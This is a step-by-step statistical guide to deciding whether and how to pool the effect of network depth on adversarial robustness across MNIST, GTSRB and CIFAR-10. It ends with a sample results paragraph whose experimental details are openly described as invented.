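1. State whether the claim concerns these datasets or new ones. An average for MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 needs only their three slopes. A claim about image classification in general needs many more datasets and a model that allows the effect to vary, such as a random-effects meta-analysis.

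2. Check which architectures the datasets share. If each dataset covers a different range of depths, the slopes answer different questions, even with dataset indicators. Going from 2 layers to 6 may help even if going from 14 to 18 does not. The researcher can repeat the analysis on the depths that all the datasets share.

3. Check that the outcomes are comparable. An accuracy under attack and a share of images proved safe are different measurements. Even the same attack can mean different things, since people can often still read an MNIST digit at ε = 0.3, while Carlini and colleagues say that a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Any exclusion for a failed or uninformative measurement belongs at this step, before the researcher looks at the slopes.

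4. Estimate the slope separately on each dataset, with an interval, and plot the results. Then test whether the slopes differ. With three datasets, a non-significant test is weak evidence that they agree.

5. Decide whether a combined number answers the question. If the slopes are similar, it usually does, and it is more precise. If they differ, it may still help someone who has to choose one design for a known mixture of images. That person should weight the slopes by the mixture. With 80% traffic signs and 10% each of the other two, the expected effect is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1.0 = +0.37 points per layer. Someone who wants to know whether depth improves robustness in general should get the three slopes and no single number.

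### Reporting the three slopes

The following results paragraph applies these steps to the three-slope example, with some invented details about the experiment.

The experiment tested the same 30 architectures on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, using one attack at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two. Each extra layer changed robust accuracy by −0.5 percentage points on MNIST (95% interval −0.89 to −0.11), +0.4 on GTSRB (0.01 to 0.79) and +1.0 on CIFAR-10 (0.61 to 1.39). These slopes differ by more than sampling error would explain (Q = 28.5, p < 0.001). The larger ε on MNIST may account for some of the difference between its slope and the other two. The analysis includes every dataset tested. The equally weighted average slope is +0.3 (0.07 to 0.53), but it becomes +0.7 without MNIST, +0.25 without GTSRB and −0.05 without CIFAR-10. This average applies only to these three datasets, which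 are too few to predict the effect of depth on a fourth.
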